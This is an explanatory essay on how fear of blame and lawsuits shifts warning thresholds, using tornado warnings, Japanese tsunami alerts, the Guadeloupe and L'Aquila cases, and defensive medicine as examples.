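In a hypothetical set of 1,000 storms, 100 produce tornadoes. Scores for storms with and without tornadoes each follow a bell curve, and the two averages are 1.2 standard deviations apart.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned of | 70 | 50 |
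| False alarms | 225 | 104 |
| False alarm ratio | 76% | 67% |
| Chance of a tornado at which she warns | 11% | 19% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in both columns. Raising the threshold cuts her false alarms by more than half, but the false alarm ratio falls by only nine points because she also has fewer hits. She avoids about six false alarms for each extra tornado she misses. In the model of blame and penalties, she would raise the threshold this much if a false alarm became nearly twice as bad for her relative to a miss, assuming she bears none of the burden of precautions and every miss is traced to her.

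Brooks and Correia plotted each year's results to see whether the Weather Service had changed its warning threshold, which would move the results along one curve, or its skill, which would shift them to another. This requires a guess about how many harmless storms forecasters considered and rightly ignored, since nobody counts them. They assumed that a tenth of the storms considered produced tornadoes. They call the figure arbitrary but say other plausible values would change the size of the results, not their direction.

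### What happened in 2012

In 1986 forecasters warned of about a quarter of US tornadoes before they touched down. By the early 2000s the share was about 70%, and it stayed near that level for a decade. Brooks and Correia attribute the rise partly to greater skill, probably because of new radar, and partly to forecasters lowering their threshold for issuing warnings in the late 1990s. Brooks had suggested the lower threshold in 2004, but only as a possible interpretation of the data, as Glahn (2005) noted in a published comment.

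The trend then reversed. Forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance in 2011, the second-best year in the series, but 63% in 2012 and an average of about 51% from 2013 to 2016. The false alarm ratio also fell, but by much less. A higher threshold for issuing warnings should have this effect. Brooks and Correia calculate that when around 75% of warnings are false alarms, changing the threshold changes the share of tornadoes warned of about twice as much as it changes the false alarm ratio.

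They found little sign that forecasters had become less skilled, since the later years lie on roughly the same curve as the years just before 2012. Tornadoes had not become much harder to predict either, since changes in the mix of weak and strong tornadoes explain less than a tenth of the fall in detection. The Weather Service's severe thunderstorm warnings changed little or not at all in 2012, and nobody had been pressing for fewer false alarms in those.

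Brooks and Correia link the change in tornado warnings to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. If officials believe that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, they can blame a disaster on too many warnings as easily as on too few. A deadly season therefore need not make forecasters more afraid of a miss, as we would expect if they were blamed only for the tornadoes they missed.

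The threshold caused only part of the fall. The Weather Service also cut the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes, and a shorter warning is more likely to expire before the tornado forms. Brooks and Correia consider the threshold more important but don't calculate how much each change contributed.

The decline was mainly in warnings of weak tornadoes, those in the bottom two of the six categories on the damage scale. For tornadoes that were warned in advance, the average warning time also fell, from about 18.8 minutes to about 15.6 minutes in 2012 to 2016. The shorter times may have caused few extra deaths, because Brooks and Correia cite research suggesting that longer warning times reduce deaths up to about 15 minutes and make little difference beyond that.

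### Are 70% false alarms too many?

The Weather Service's official goals for tornado warnings are to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, give at least 13 minutes' warning on average and keep the false alarm ratio at or below 71%. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) evaluated the service for the Commerce Department's inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. They found that it had met the false alarm goal in 9 of the previous 12 years but had missed the other two goals in every year since 2011.

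Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. They also found large differences between local offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, which might reflect training, staffing or experience. A national average can therefore hide some offices that warn too readily and others that warn too late.

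The service may not yet be skilled enough to meet the goals for both detection and false alarms. In the invented example, a forecaster who detects 72% of tornadoes has a false alarm ratio of about 77%, and one who keeps the ratio to 71% detects only about 58%. To meet both goals, a forecaster would need the two groups of storms to be about 1.44 standard deviations apart, while Brooks and Correia estimate that the real separation from 2008 to 2011 was roughly 1 to 1.35. This comparison makes the goals look slightly harder to meet than they are, because the official detection figure gives partial credit for warnings issued after a tornado has touched down.

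When forecasters can't meet both their false alarm goal and their detection goal, they set the warning threshold to suit the one their managers emphasise. They raise it to limit false alarms and lower it to detect more events. The false alarm goal alone can't explain what happened in 2012, since the service also had goals for detection and lead time. The likelier cause is that the people running the system began to care more about false alarms.

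Whether that change corrected over-rating or caused under-rating depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed tornadoes. At a false alarm ratio of 70%, heeding warnings is worthwhile on average if the burden of taking shelter is less than 30% of the losses it prevents when a tornado comes. But that average includes many easy cases, and the threshold should be judged by the most doubtful storm that still gets a warning. In the invented example, that storm had an 11% chance of producing a tornado before the change and a 19% chance after it.

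If taking shelter costs a twentieth of the losses it prevents, both thresholds are too high, and forecasters were understating the danger even when about three in four warnings were false alarms. If it costs a fifth, the old threshold was too low and the new one is about right. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the costs of false alarms and missed tornadoes, so we can't conclude from the 70% figure that tornado warnings overstate the danger.

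The best argument for the higher threshold is that the extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes. In its reply in the 2025 evaluation, the Weather Service's parent agency said that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had met its lead-time goal for the most damaging tornadoes since 2008, though it missed the goal overall. Still, a forecaster must decide whether to issue a warning before she knows how strong a tornado will be, and even a weak one can kill someone who had no warning.

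The official goals don't help her make that trade. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the targets stay the same whatever a tornado's intensity or its effect on life and property. Under the detection goal, a forecaster loses as much credit for missing a brief tornado in an empty field as for missing one that flattens a town.

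## Why do officials order tsunami alarms and evacuations that prove unnecessary?

US tornado forecasters issue so many warnings that Brooks and Correia could track their threshold for issuing one from year to year. Officials who deal with tsunamis, volcanoes and earthquakes leave no such record, because many face only one serious crisis in a career. We therefore have to judge their orders by what they knew and what they stood to lose at the time.

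### Japan assumes the worst for 15 minutes

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. Three minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast tsunami waves of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. Field surveys later found that waves had reached up to 16 metres at Ofunato, in Iwate, according to the agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013). About 20,000 people died or went missing.

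The agency has to be quick because a tsunami can reach the Japanese coast within minutes. Its computers take an earthquake's location and magnitude and look up the closest match in a database of simulated tsunamis. The quick magnitude estimate uses shaking with periods of up to about five seconds. Above magnitude 8, a bigger earthquake produces more long-period waves but hardly any more short-period ones, so the quick method can't distinguish a giant earthquake from a large one. In 2011 it gave 7.9 for a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which released about 45 times as much energy as a 7.9 would.

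The forecasters had no obvious reason to doubt the magnitude estimate of 7.9, since researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. A slower calculation should have corrected it after about 15 minutes, but the shaking overwhelmed most of the instruments. Twenty-eight minutes after the earthquake, the agency doubled its forecast for Iwate to 6 metres because a buoy 10 km offshore had recorded a sudden rise in the sea. About 15 minutes later, it raised the forecast to more than 10 metres. The agency thinks the first forecast may have led some people to trust their seawalls and delay leaving.

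Since March 2013 the agency has checked whether its quick magnitude could be too low, for instance by looking at how large an area shook strongly. If so, the forecasters assume the largest fault they expect in that area, or a maximum magnitude fixed in advance. They still issue a first warning within about three minutes, but it describes the coming waves only as "Huge" or "High", and may include a headline comparing them to those of 2011. After about 15 minutes, when they should have a reliable magnitude, they switch to heights in metres.

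Most of these first warnings will probably be too high. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so only about a tenth of those above magnitude 8 should reach 9. The share among these warnings should be larger, because the agency assumes the maximum only when it suspects an underestimate. Under the cost-loss rule, a one-in-ten chance justifies the bigger evacuation if moving the extra people costs less than a tenth of the losses it would prevent in a giant tsunami. Many of them would only have to walk uphill and wait a short time.

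The agency argues that a second warning may not reach everyone, for example if the power fails. A person who has climbed a hill and misses the update stays there longer than necessary, but someone who stayed at home because of a 3-metre forecast and then lost power never hears that the forecast has risen to 10 metres.

So the agency overestimates on purpose, but I wouldn't count that as over-rating.

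The agency published the rule beforehand, uses a word when it doesn't know enough to give a number, and replaces the word with a number as soon as it has measurements. A rater who only wanted to avoid blame would have little reason to promise a quick downgrade.

Other parts of the reform are less transparent. The agency now announces the top of each height range "to create a sense of urgency", so it announces a forecast of 3.1 metres as 5 metres. During a major warning, it withholds measurements of 1 metre or less and reports only that it is observing the tsunami. It is reasonable to worry that low measurements will mislead people, because later waves are often higher, and in 2011 an early report of a 0.2-metre wave may have persuaded people to stay. But these practices don't end after 15 minutes, and a resident who hears "5 metres" can't tell whether the forecasters expect three or five.

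On 30 July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, the agency first forecast waves of up to 1 metre on Japan's Pacific coast and later raised this to 3 metres. The highest wave that gauges in Japan recorded was 1.3 metres. The forecast was right, because "3 metres" in the agency's scheme covers everything from 1 to 3 metres, though it may have looked like a large overestimate to people who had evacuated. The earthquake didn't test the maximum-magnitude rule, because it was far enough away for the agency to measure it before the waves arrived. A proper test needs an earthquake close to Japan that is giant or looks giant.

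### Guadeloupe, 1976

Officials on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, had months to decide what to do about La Soufrière volcano, but scientists contradicted one another. The volcano had averaged about 15 small earthquakes a month for two decades. The number began to climb in mid-1975, and on 8 July 1976 an explosion caused 20 minutes of darkness. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an evacuation order.

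It was a steam explosion, which happens when underground heat boils trapped water and can throw out old rock without any new magma. The greater fear was a magmatic eruption like the one that destroyed Saint-Pierre, on nearby Martinique, in 1902. Many of the scientists believed that the worst blast would come near the start of such an eruption, as it had in 1902. If they were right, by the time clearer signs appeared it could be too late to evacuate.

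According to *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014), the French president visited in May and asked for a "zero risk" policy. In July Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris geophysics institute, judged that no magma was involved and that deadly flows of hot gas and ash were extremely unlikely. Other scientists disagreed, and on 26 July Tazieff left for Ecuador.

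On 10 August John Tomblin, a volcano expert from Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption. Two days later the volcano vented ash containing what looked like fresh volcanic glass, a sign of new magma. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told officials they had to evacuate the danger area. The préfet, who represented the French state on the island, ordered out about 73,600 people, some of whom had already left. The evacuation ended in December and cost an estimated $342 million. Steam explosions continued until March 1977, but there was no magmatic eruption and nobody died.

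Claude Allègre, the institute's new director, arrived on 28 August, almost two weeks after the evacuation order. His quarrel with Tazieff, for which the crisis is often remembered, was therefore about how long the danger would last and when people could return. On 31 August, a day after an explosion injured him at the summit, Tazieff advised that people could safely go back to work during the day. In mid-September Allègre and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic reading and that major events were likely within weeks or months.

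A few days later Allègre told the préfet that the ash contained no fresh glass. Scientists eventually traced the misleading fragments to an eruption in 1530. The institute still removed Tazieff as head of its observatories in October, and he resigned. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that people go home.

Tazieff was right that no magmatic eruption was coming, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that his judgement was sound. He may also have been wrong about the magma, since the more widely accepted explanation today is that it moved at depth but did not erupt.

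Hincks and colleagues tried to work out how likely an eruption should have looked at the time. They built a Bayesian belief network, which links things nobody can see, such as rising magma, to things people can observe, such as earthquakes, gas and ash. Over two days in 2007, seven volcanologists estimated the strength of each link, giving a middle value and a range. For instance, they estimated how likely the ground would be to deform if magma had entered at depth. The researchers then entered the observations from 1975 to 1977 date by date and ran the calculation 10,000 times to see how much the experts' uncertainty affected the result.

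Until early July 1976, the chance of a magmatic eruption within three months was almost certainly below 1%. It rose to about 30% on 9 July, dipped slightly by 13 August, and peaked at the end of August, when the average estimate was about 40% for a magmatic eruption and 50% for no eruption of any kind. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational, and that scientists who were certain either way had little basis for their certainty.

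The 40% figure shouldn't be used to defend the order, though, because it applies to a date 16 days later and depends on counting the supposed fresh glass as a real observation. The estimate of just under 30% for mid-August is fairer, but it might also be too high. Hincks and colleagues accept that some of their probabilities may be too high and that a bigger panel would have been better. Tomblin's figures at the time multiply to 12.5%. The order looks sound on either estimate. Even at 12.5%, evacuating would save about 460 lives on average if a large eruption would have killed just one in twenty of the people living there.

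The president's demand for zero risk may have made the préfet quicker to act on alarming advice, but it can't explain the timing of the evacuation. A préfet who followed that policy to the letter would have evacuated people if there was any chance of an eruption. Instead, on 10 July, two days after the first explosion, he asked people to return to normal life, and nearly all of them were home by 22 July. Retrospective estimates suggest that an eruption was about as likely then as in mid-August, but the advice had changed by August. The head of the local observatory, who saw no immediate danger in July, was one of the three scientists who called for the evacuation in August.

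The préfet of Guadeloupe clearly overstated the danger on 16 August, the day after the evacuation order, when he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Even at the peak of the crisis, the retrospective estimate for no eruption was about one in two. A far smaller danger than he claimed was enough to justify the order he had already given.

### What the L'Aquila court punished

Earthquake scientists have even less evidence on which to base a warning, because small tremors are seldom followed by a large earthquake and many large earthquakes happen without earlier tremors. Tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when members of the Major Risks Commission, a national panel of scientists, met there with civil protection officials on 31 March 2009. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

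Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, had given a television interview before the meeting. He told viewers that scientists considered the situation favourable, because the tremors were steadily discharging energy. When the interviewer proposed a glass of local wine, he agreed and named a Montepulciano. The station broadcast the interview after the meeting without explaining that he had recorded it earlier, as Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019), in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, recount. (Dolce was one of the defendants in the trial that followed.)

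In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six others of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, suspended until the appeals were over. He held them responsible for 29 of the deaths, finding that these victims would normally have left their homes after a small shock but stayed in that night because of the reassurances.

The judge convicted the seven defendants in the L'Aquila trial for assessing the risk carelessly and for giving the public the impression that a strong earthquake was not coming, which nobody could know. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* shows from the judgment that many scientists were wrong to think the seven had been punished for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes, and he did not convict anyone for failing to order an evacuation.

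He punished the defendants for understating the danger. They could have met his standard without raising any alarm, by telling people that a strong earthquake was unlikely but possible and that those in weak buildings had good reason to be careful.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted six of the seven and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and the Supreme Court upheld that result a year later. The appeal judges held that the experts should be judged by the science of the time, and that only De Bernardinis had wrongly reassured the public. They cited testimony that only 0.1 to 0.3% of Italian earthquake sequences in the previous 30 years had preceded an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. At 0.2%, evacuating for every sequence would produce about 499 false alarms for each correct one.

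For the two years between the verdict and the appeal, Italian scientists had to guess what the courts would demand of them. Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that such uncertainty can make people too cautious, particularly when the penalty is severe.

### The night in Garfagnana

An apparent example came three months after the verdict, when a magnitude 4.8 earthquake on 25 January 2013 shook the Garfagnana, a Tuscan valley that had suffered a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in 1920. Tremors continued for a week. At 21:00 on 31 January the Civil Protection Department warned the mayor of Castelnuovo of possible strong tremors, according to a timeline in *Earthquakes* (2013), a page on the local news site barganews. At 22:19 the mayor advised residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, and twenty minutes later the mayor of Barga invited people in tall or vulnerable buildings to leave. Thousands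 of people were advised to sleep in their cars or in school shelters, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes, but no tremors occurred that night.

The next day Franco Gabrielli, head of the Civil Protection Department, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, argued in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* that if scientists think a risk is between zero and 40%, they will now report 40% to protect themselves, even if they believe it is closer to zero.

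Her explanation doesn't fit the known facts of that day well. According to barganews, Stefano Gresta, head of the national geophysics institute, said its note was one of two it had sent every day since the tremors began. A magnitude 3.3 shock had occurred further south than the earlier ones, and the institute said a newly active fault might cause more. Gresta thought the technical wording, passed on unchanged, had alarmed mayors who were already tense. None of the accounts includes a probability, inflated or otherwise.

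Gresta was defending his own institute. But at about 3 a.m. the department sent out a clarification in which the institute denied having forecast strong earthquakes, according to a television report reproduced in *Per una protezione, veramente civile* (2013), a leaflet by the trade union USB. A strong earthquake could still have come that night, so scientists who cared only about protecting themselves would have let the alarm stand.

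The mayors made the decision, and they had reasons to warn people regardless of the court case. They had a written warning from the national government. If they had kept it to themselves and an earthquake had followed, people would have blamed them, while a night outdoors did the mayors themselves very little harm. "We couldn't do otherwise," one of them told reporters, according to Blitz Quotidiano (2013), an Italian news site. The verdict plausibly made failing to warn people look even worse to them, but so did the 2009 earthquake itself and the deadly 2012 earthquakes in the neighbouring region of Emilia.

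The Garfagnana had a similar alarm in 1985, 27 years before the L'Aquila verdict. On the evening of 23 January, a newsreader on Italian television announced that a dangerous earthquake might strike the area within 48 hours. Scientists had raised the alarm after a single shock that morning because past records suggested that another was probable. Thousands of people fled by car through rain and fog and blocked the mountain roads (l'Unità, 1985), but no earthquake came. The BBC's statement that people in the valley had "never panicked like this before" is therefore wrong.

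After the 1985 alarm proved unnecessary, critics attacked Enzo Boschi, who ran the geophysics institute, and the head of civil protection was accused of raising a false alarm. Boschi and Franco Barberi, who chaired the risk commission that year, were both involved in the alarm. A court later convicted both men of not alarming people enough (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012), but an appeal court later overturned the convictions.

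Gabrielli had a stake in the matter. Three days after the verdict, he told a parliamentary committee that "defensive science" would lead Italy to systematically evacuate the entire country. The transcript, the Camera dei Deputati's *Audizione del Capo del Dipartimento della Protezione civile, prefetto Franco Gabrielli* (2012), shows he was asking for a law to limit scientists' liability. He had predicted the effect, which counts in his favour. But the Garfagnana alarm helped his case for the law, and the main competing explanation was that his own department had forwarded a technical note without explaining it. He also praised the mayors for acting responsibly, which is odd because they had just spread a needless alarm.

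The trial may have contributed in a way that neither he nor Maffini described. Gresta told the BBC that scientists had become more aware that they must limit themselves to their results and interpretations. Gabrielli told parliament that the risk commission no longer gave its findings directly to the public. Scientists who stop explaining what a tremor means for a town are safer from prosecution, but a mayor who reads the note without that explanation may assume the worst. Fear of blame would then have caused an unnecessary alarm without anyone exaggerating the probability.

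According to the figures in the appeal, the chance of a magnitude 5 earthquake was a fraction of 1%, though perhaps higher than usual because this sequence had begun with a 4.8. At those odds, emptying hospitals is much harder to defend than Barga's advice to people in vulnerable buildings. That advice is defensible because a night of mild inconvenience is a small burden for someone who would otherwise stay under a weak roof.

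Counting how often officials advised people to leave could test the claim about the verdict better than any of these interviews. Italy has at least ten earthquake sequences a year. If the convictions made officials more willing to evacuate people, the share of sequences that led to such advice should have risen after October 2012, compared with the years just after the L'Aquila earthquake, and fallen again after the acquittals. The BBC reported that officials were issuing evacuation orders "much more readily", but its only example was Garfagnana. The verdict probably made the mayors more cautious that night. It is not known whether they would have acted differently without it, and the events of 1985 are a good reason to doubt that they would have.

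## Does fear of lawsuits make doctors rate cases as more serious?

Medicine offers more evidence than the L'Aquila verdict, which was a single event. American doctors face the threat of a malpractice suit throughout their careers, and researchers have asked hundreds of them how it affects their judgement. One large group of patients has no right to sue, so doctors' decisions about them can be compared with decisions about patients who can.

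Defensive medicine consists largely of extra tests, but the same fear of lawsuits could also affect the diagnosis itself, which is a kind of hazard rating. Pathologists, for example, diagnose disease from tissue samples. They may rate a mole as harmless, dysplastic (abnormal but not cancer) or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The surgeon uses that rating to decide how much more skin to remove.

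When a pathologist rates a skin lesion as more serious than it is, the patient has the operation and usually an insurer pays for it. But if she rates a melanoma as harmless and it spreads, another expert can look at the same slide years later and testify about what she should have seen. Missed melanomas are the most common cause of malpractice claims against pathologists, according to *Malpractice Concerns, Defensive Medicine, and the Histopathology Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Lesions* (Titus, Reisch and colleagues, 2018).

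### What pathologists report

Titus and colleagues asked 207 pathologists in ten US states whether concern about malpractice influenced their diagnoses of moles and melanomas. Fifty-seven (27.5%) said it pushed them towards a more severe diagnosis, and only three said towards a less severe one.

Far more of the pathologists took precautions that don't themselves change the rating. Because of malpractice concerns, 92.3% asked for second opinions, 87.0% asked for more slides from the same tissue, and 66.2% recommended that a surgeon take another sample. Overall, 95.2% reported at least one of the four protective steps in the survey. These steps may be defensive, since 86% of the pathologists believed that a second opinion protected them from lawsuits. But they aren't over-rating, because a second opinion can lower a diagnosis as well as raise it.

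Carney and colleagues (2016) got a higher figure from the same 207 people. According to MDedge's medical news report *Survey finds malpractice concerns increase dermatopathologist use of tests, recuts*, 53% said malpractice concerns led them to choose the more severe diagnosis in borderline cases. The two figures are compatible, because a pathologist who chooses the more severe diagnosis only when she can't decide might fairly say that lawsuits don't influence her diagnoses in general.

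The 53% figure also makes the problem look larger than it is, because borderline cases are uncommon. More than half of the pathologists told Titus and colleagues that they remained uncertain about fewer than 5% of these lesions. The average caseload was 125 a month, so a pathologist who was uncertain about 5% and upgraded all of those cases would change about six diagnoses a month.

Those six are the cases in which experts disagree most. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes an experiment in which pathologists agreed only 50% of the time when distinguishing severe dysplasia from early invasive melanoma. If such a lesion later spread, the patient's lawyer could easily find an expert who would have called it melanoma. The pathologist can't know which expert a jury would believe, and that kind of legal uncertainty can make people too cautious.

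A pathologist can recommend more surgery in a borderline case without overstating the danger. If the chance of melanoma is 30% and the operation is minor, the cost-loss rule may well favour operating, and she can still report her doubt. In a later survey of 160 skin pathologists, *Malpractice and Patient Safety Concerns* (Reisch, Flores and colleagues, 2020), 85% said malpractice concerns led them to add caveats about how difficult a lesion was to diagnose. A pathologist does overstate the hazard if she writes "melanoma" about a lesion she thinks is probably harmless, and the patient's other doctors may rely on that diagnosis for years.

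Pathologists who had been sued were no more likely to report upgrading, meaning that malpractice concerns pushed them towards graver diagnoses. Three of the 12 whose suits concerned moles or melanomas (25%) reported it, compared with 29.5% of those who had never been sued. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter. After Titus and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the results were consistent with a past suit cutting the odds of upgrading by almost four-fifths or more than tripling them. Carney and colleagues thought that pathologists might become cautious without being sued themselves, because they hear about their colleagues' suits.

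Experience made a clearer difference. Only 11% of pathologists with at least 20 years of experience reported that fear of lawsuits pushed them to rate cases as more serious, compared with 35% of the rest. Titus and colleagues suggest that experience brings confidence. Older pathologists may also fear lawsuits less because they have less of their career left to lose.

### Do their readings match?

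Many doctors, like the head of Italy's civil protection department, would benefit from limits on liability, so they have a reason to blame lawyers for waste. A survey in which nearly all of them report defensive habits supports the case for those limits. But they might also be too embarrassed to admit that fear affects their diagnoses. A better test is to give pathologists the same slides and see which of them report more serious diagnoses.

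Kerr, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) compared pathologists' views on overdiagnosis with their own diagnoses in *Dermatopathologist Perceptions of Melanocytic Skin Lesion Overdiagnosis and Association With Diagnostic Behaviors*. They asked 115 skin pathologists whether overdiagnosis of melanocytic skin lesions was a public health problem, and each pathologist diagnosed 18 cases from a pool of 90. About a third (35%) thought invasive melanoma was overdiagnosed, and 68% thought abnormal moles were. The pathologists who thought invasive melanoma was overdiagnosed were no less likely to diagnose it. Their odds of doing so were about 10% higher than their colleagues', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

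That experiment tested beliefs about overdiagnosis, not fear of lawsuits. It shows that a pathologist's opinion about whether her profession exaggerates poorly predicts how she reads a slide. Similarly, in the survey by Titus and colleagues, pathologists who thought their profession was calling harmless lesions melanoma were just as likely as the others to say that malpractice concerns made their own diagnoses more serious.

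A larger study found that specialist training does predict more severe diagnoses. Kerr and her colleagues analysed more than 11,000 diagnoses of 240 skin lesions by 338 pathologists, according to the University of Washington. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* reports that pathologists with specialist training in skin disease gave more severe diagnoses than general pathologists who looked at the same lesions. Among the specialists, those who saw more of these lesions in their own practice also gave more severe diagnoses.

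Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to explain this gap. In the survey by Titus and colleagues, similar shares of specialists (28.4%) and other pathologists (27.0%) said malpractice concerns pushed them towards a more serious diagnosis. Specialists may be better at spotting early melanoma, or their training may have taught them to use a lower threshold for diagnosing it.

Pathologists' thresholds for diagnosing melanoma have also shifted over time. At Massachusetts General Hospital, pathologists re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They classified as melanoma about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called abnormal moles. Lawsuits could have contributed to that shift if they made the whole profession more cautious, but so could new research on early melanoma. The re-reading can't separate the two effects.

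These experiments have a weakness as tests of defensive rating, because no patient is waiting for the result of a study slide and nobody can sue over one. A pathologist who upgrades doubtful cases at work out of fear might give her honest opinion in a study. If upgrading has become a habit, she would do it in the study too, but so might a colleague who learned it from a teacher and doesn't worry about lawsuits.

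Second opinions on real patients avoid this problem. If fear made pathologists exaggerate, expert reviewers should lower diagnoses more often than they raise them. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports on 121 lesions that two specialists re-examined at a regional melanoma unit. The specialists reached a radically different diagnosis in a quarter of the cases. In those cases, 46.7% of the original diagnoses had been too mild and 50% too severe. This doesn't look like a strong upward bias, though there were only about 30 serious disagreements, and the specialists might share their profession's caution.

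*Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles on unnecessary testing, cites research by Sanabria and colleagues in which pathologists who were concerned about litigation tended to need less evidence before diagnosing a tumour as malignant or indeterminate. But anxious people may worry more about both lawsuits and missing a cancer, so the link doesn't prove that removing the threat of lawsuits would change their diagnoses.

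### Mammograms

Radiologists' ratings are better recorded than pathologists' because screening programmes count how often each radiologist recalls a woman for more tests after a mammogram. A recall means the radiologist rated the mammogram as possibly cancer, and most recalls are false alarms.

Elmore and colleagues (2005) surveyed radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire and compared the answers of 124 of them with their recall rates. In the survey, 72.4% said malpractice concerns moderately or greatly increased how much imaging they recommended, and 58.5% said the same of biopsies, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005).

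The radiologists' recall rates ranged from 1.8% to 26.2%. Elmore and colleagues found no direct association between these rates and concern about malpractice, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*. This suggests that fear doesn't explain much of the variation. Radiologists who had faced a claim unrelated to mammography recalled fewer women (8.9%) than those who had never faced a claim (11.2%).

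Elmore and colleagues offered two explanations: radiologists may overestimate how much malpractice concerns affect them, or the concerns may affect all radiologists, including those who have never been sued. If fear led every American radiologist to recall an extra three women in a hundred, comparing them with one another would not reveal the effect.

A third possibility is that the most frightened radiologists had already quit mammography. In a related study, about a third of radiologists had considered giving it up because of malpractice concerns. If lawsuits drive nervous radiologists out, those who continue after being sued will be calmer than average, which could explain their lower recall rate.

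Comparing countries can reveal the effect of a fear that all American radiologists share, but countries also differ in other ways. North American screening programmes rated more mammograms as abnormal than programmes elsewhere without finding more breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice fears may initiate more false-positive mammograms in North America*. Elmore suspected that malpractice concerns were partly responsible. But the countries also differed in which women they screened, how they screened them, and how they defined an abnormal mammogram. A lower threshold for rating a mammogram abnormal should, by itself, find at least a few more cancers, so either the extra abnormal ratings went to women with almost no chance of cancer, or the programmes differed in more than their threshold.

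Radiologists also overestimate their chance of being sued, by a factor of four according to Elmore. In 2002 they put their chance of a suit in the next five years at 41%, while 8% reported one in the previous five, according to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%.

That error matters a great deal in the model of the forecaster's incentives. Suppose a radiologist bears none of the burden of further tests, her penalty for a false alarm is 1, and her actual penalty for a miss averages 9, allowing for the chance that nobody sues. She would recall women whose chance of cancer was above 10%. If she believes the penalty for a miss is four times as large, her threshold falls to about 3%. So even if a legal system set penalties perfectly, doctors who overestimated them could still over-rate cases.

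### Patients who could not sue

To measure the effect of liability, researchers need to compare similar doctors treating similar patients, where only some of the patients can sue. The US military health system comes close to allowing this comparison. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that stops active-duty service members from suing over negligent care at military hospitals. The rule doesn't apply to their families, or to anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital.

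| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides immunity from lawsuits, so Frakes and Gruber used the families and retirees to adjust for those other differences. Suppose military hospitals spend 10% less than civilian ones on family members, who can sue at either, and 15% less on active-duty patients. The additional five percentage points would be an estimate of the effect of immunity from lawsuits.

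The estimate could still be wrong if active-duty patients with more serious illnesses tended to choose one kind of hospital, so Frakes and Gruber also looked at military hospitals that closed. When a closure moved active-duty patients into civilian care, they gained the right to sue without having chosen to switch.

Both methods gave an effect of about 5% on spending on hospital inpatients. Most of the difference was in diagnosis. Patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research of an earlier version of the study. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. (Service members can now claim compensation for malpractice at military hospitals, but they still can't sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical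 Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023).)

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to the patients who couldn't sue. If that is right, many of the extra tests that lawsuits prompt are for dangers too unlikely to justify the expense, and the doctors who order them are like raters whose threshold is too low.

That conclusion is tentative. The measures of harm included deaths and hospital readmissions, but most active-duty patients are fairly young and healthy, so few would die soon after a missed test. An overlooked cancer might not show up for years. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending "suggestive", and NBER reports that the evidence on quality of care is also inconclusive.

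The 5% figure could also be too low. The same military doctor may see soldiers, who can't sue, and their spouses, who can. If she treats them alike out of habit, the comparison will miss some of the caution that comes from fear of lawsuits.

The study doesn't show whether immunity changed the diagnoses doctors recorded. A doctor can order a scan for a patient with a 1% chance of a blood clot and record that chance honestly. So the military study is good evidence that liability lowers the threshold for investigating a danger, but much weaker evidence that it makes doctors exaggerate the danger once they have investigated.

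### Caesareans in military hospitals

Frakes and Gruber also studied childbirth in the same health system and found signs of the opposite effect. Immunity from lawsuits seemed to increase the use of caesareans, so fear of being sued had apparently made doctors less willing to perform them.

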